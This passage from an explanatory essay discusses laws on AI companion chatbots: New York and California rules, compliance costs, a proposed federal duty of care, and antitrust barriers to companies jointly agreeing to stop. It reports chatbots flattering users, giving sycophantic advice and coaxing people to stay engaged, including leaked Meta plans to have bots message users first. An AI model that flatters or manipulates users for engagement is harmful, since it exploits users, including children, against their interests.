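New York's law does not. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". According to Brinsa, the organization worries that a chatbot could break the law by telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". In its other example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, and the rule against using old personal information might stop the chatbot from giving a warning.

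Suppose a tutoring chatbot sends New York teenagers a million replies a month, and one in 10,000 counts as flattery. If each of those 100 replies is a separate violation, the company risks up to $2.5 million a month. It might exclude everyone under 18 instead. The state's Business Council feared this outcome, arguing in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

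Compliance costs can also favor large companies, which can spread the cost of an audit over more users. *SB 1119*, a California State Assembly analysis of the bill of that name, records an industry group's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. OpenAI, which supported the bill, may think the protections are good for children, and it can also afford them more easily than a small rival can.

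### Ways around the rules

A company might try to escape a law by calling its companion something else. The California Legislature partly anticipated this in SB 243, which exempts video game characters only if they stick to the game and can't discuss mental health or sexually explicit conduct. New York's definition depends on how the product responds, so a companion marketed as a study assistant is still covered. A court can also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

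Developers who move abroad are a more serious problem. New York's law applies to any operator whose chatbot reaches users in the state, but the attorney general may struggle to collect penalties from a small developer overseas. Persuading Apple and Google to remove the app might work better. There is no comparable way to stop a person from downloading a model and running it at home.

The strictest rules also protect only minors. A company can comply by checking ages and go on coaxing adults. If few minors pay for subscriptions, complying may lose it little revenue, and competition for adult users will keep rewarding the same behavior. The participants in the farewell experiment and in the studies of sycophantic advice were influenced even though they were adults. There is still an argument for leaving adults alone, since some of those who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o had used the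 model for months and knew what they wanted.

### The case for a duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a broader federal rule in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). It wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would legally require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would also have to test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results.

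The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary promises. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Even if the large companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. This is a reason to apply one rule to every company, but also to doubt any rule that small or foreign developers can ignore.

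A duty of care avoids some of the problems with New York's list. A new manipulative tactic could breach the duty even if no legislator had thought of it. A company that tested its product carefully would not necessarily be liable for one flattering reply in 10,000. But companies would have to wait for courts to decide which harms they should have foreseen and what counts as reasonable care.

A duty on its own could discourage companies from looking for harm, because a family's lawyers could use an internal study to prove that the company knew about the danger. Compulsory tests with public results would stop companies from benefiting by not looking, and would make exposure more likely. In the $80 million example, a 0.5% monthly chance of exposure gives an expected loss of $0.4 million a month, half of what the company gains from manipulation. If publication raised the chance to 2%, the expected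 loss would be $1.6 million and manipulation would no longer pay. Without publication, the total loss would have to rise to $320 million to deter the company as strongly.

The proposal covers only minors, like most of the laws it would add to. It could still help some adults if companies found it easier to fix a fault for everyone than to maintain two versions of a chatbot.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

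In the earlier example of three chatbot companies whose customers judge the industry as a whole, each company would earn $1.50 more per subscriber each month if all three stopped coaxing. An agreement among them to stop might therefore seem to make a law unnecessary.

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors about how they will compete, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court would not accept the defense that competition itself was harmful. Such strictness makes sense because companies that agreed to make their chatbots less engaging could also use the agreement to spend less on improving them, and outsiders might not be able to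 tell.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers have not proved this, and courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing restraint with rivals.

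Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, in *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do together.

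Companies already have some lawful options. Each can decide on its own to stop coaxing its users, though it then bears the cost alone. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. And companies can usually submit their chatbots to the same independent test of how they flatter users or handle goodbyes, provided each company decides for itself what to do about its score.
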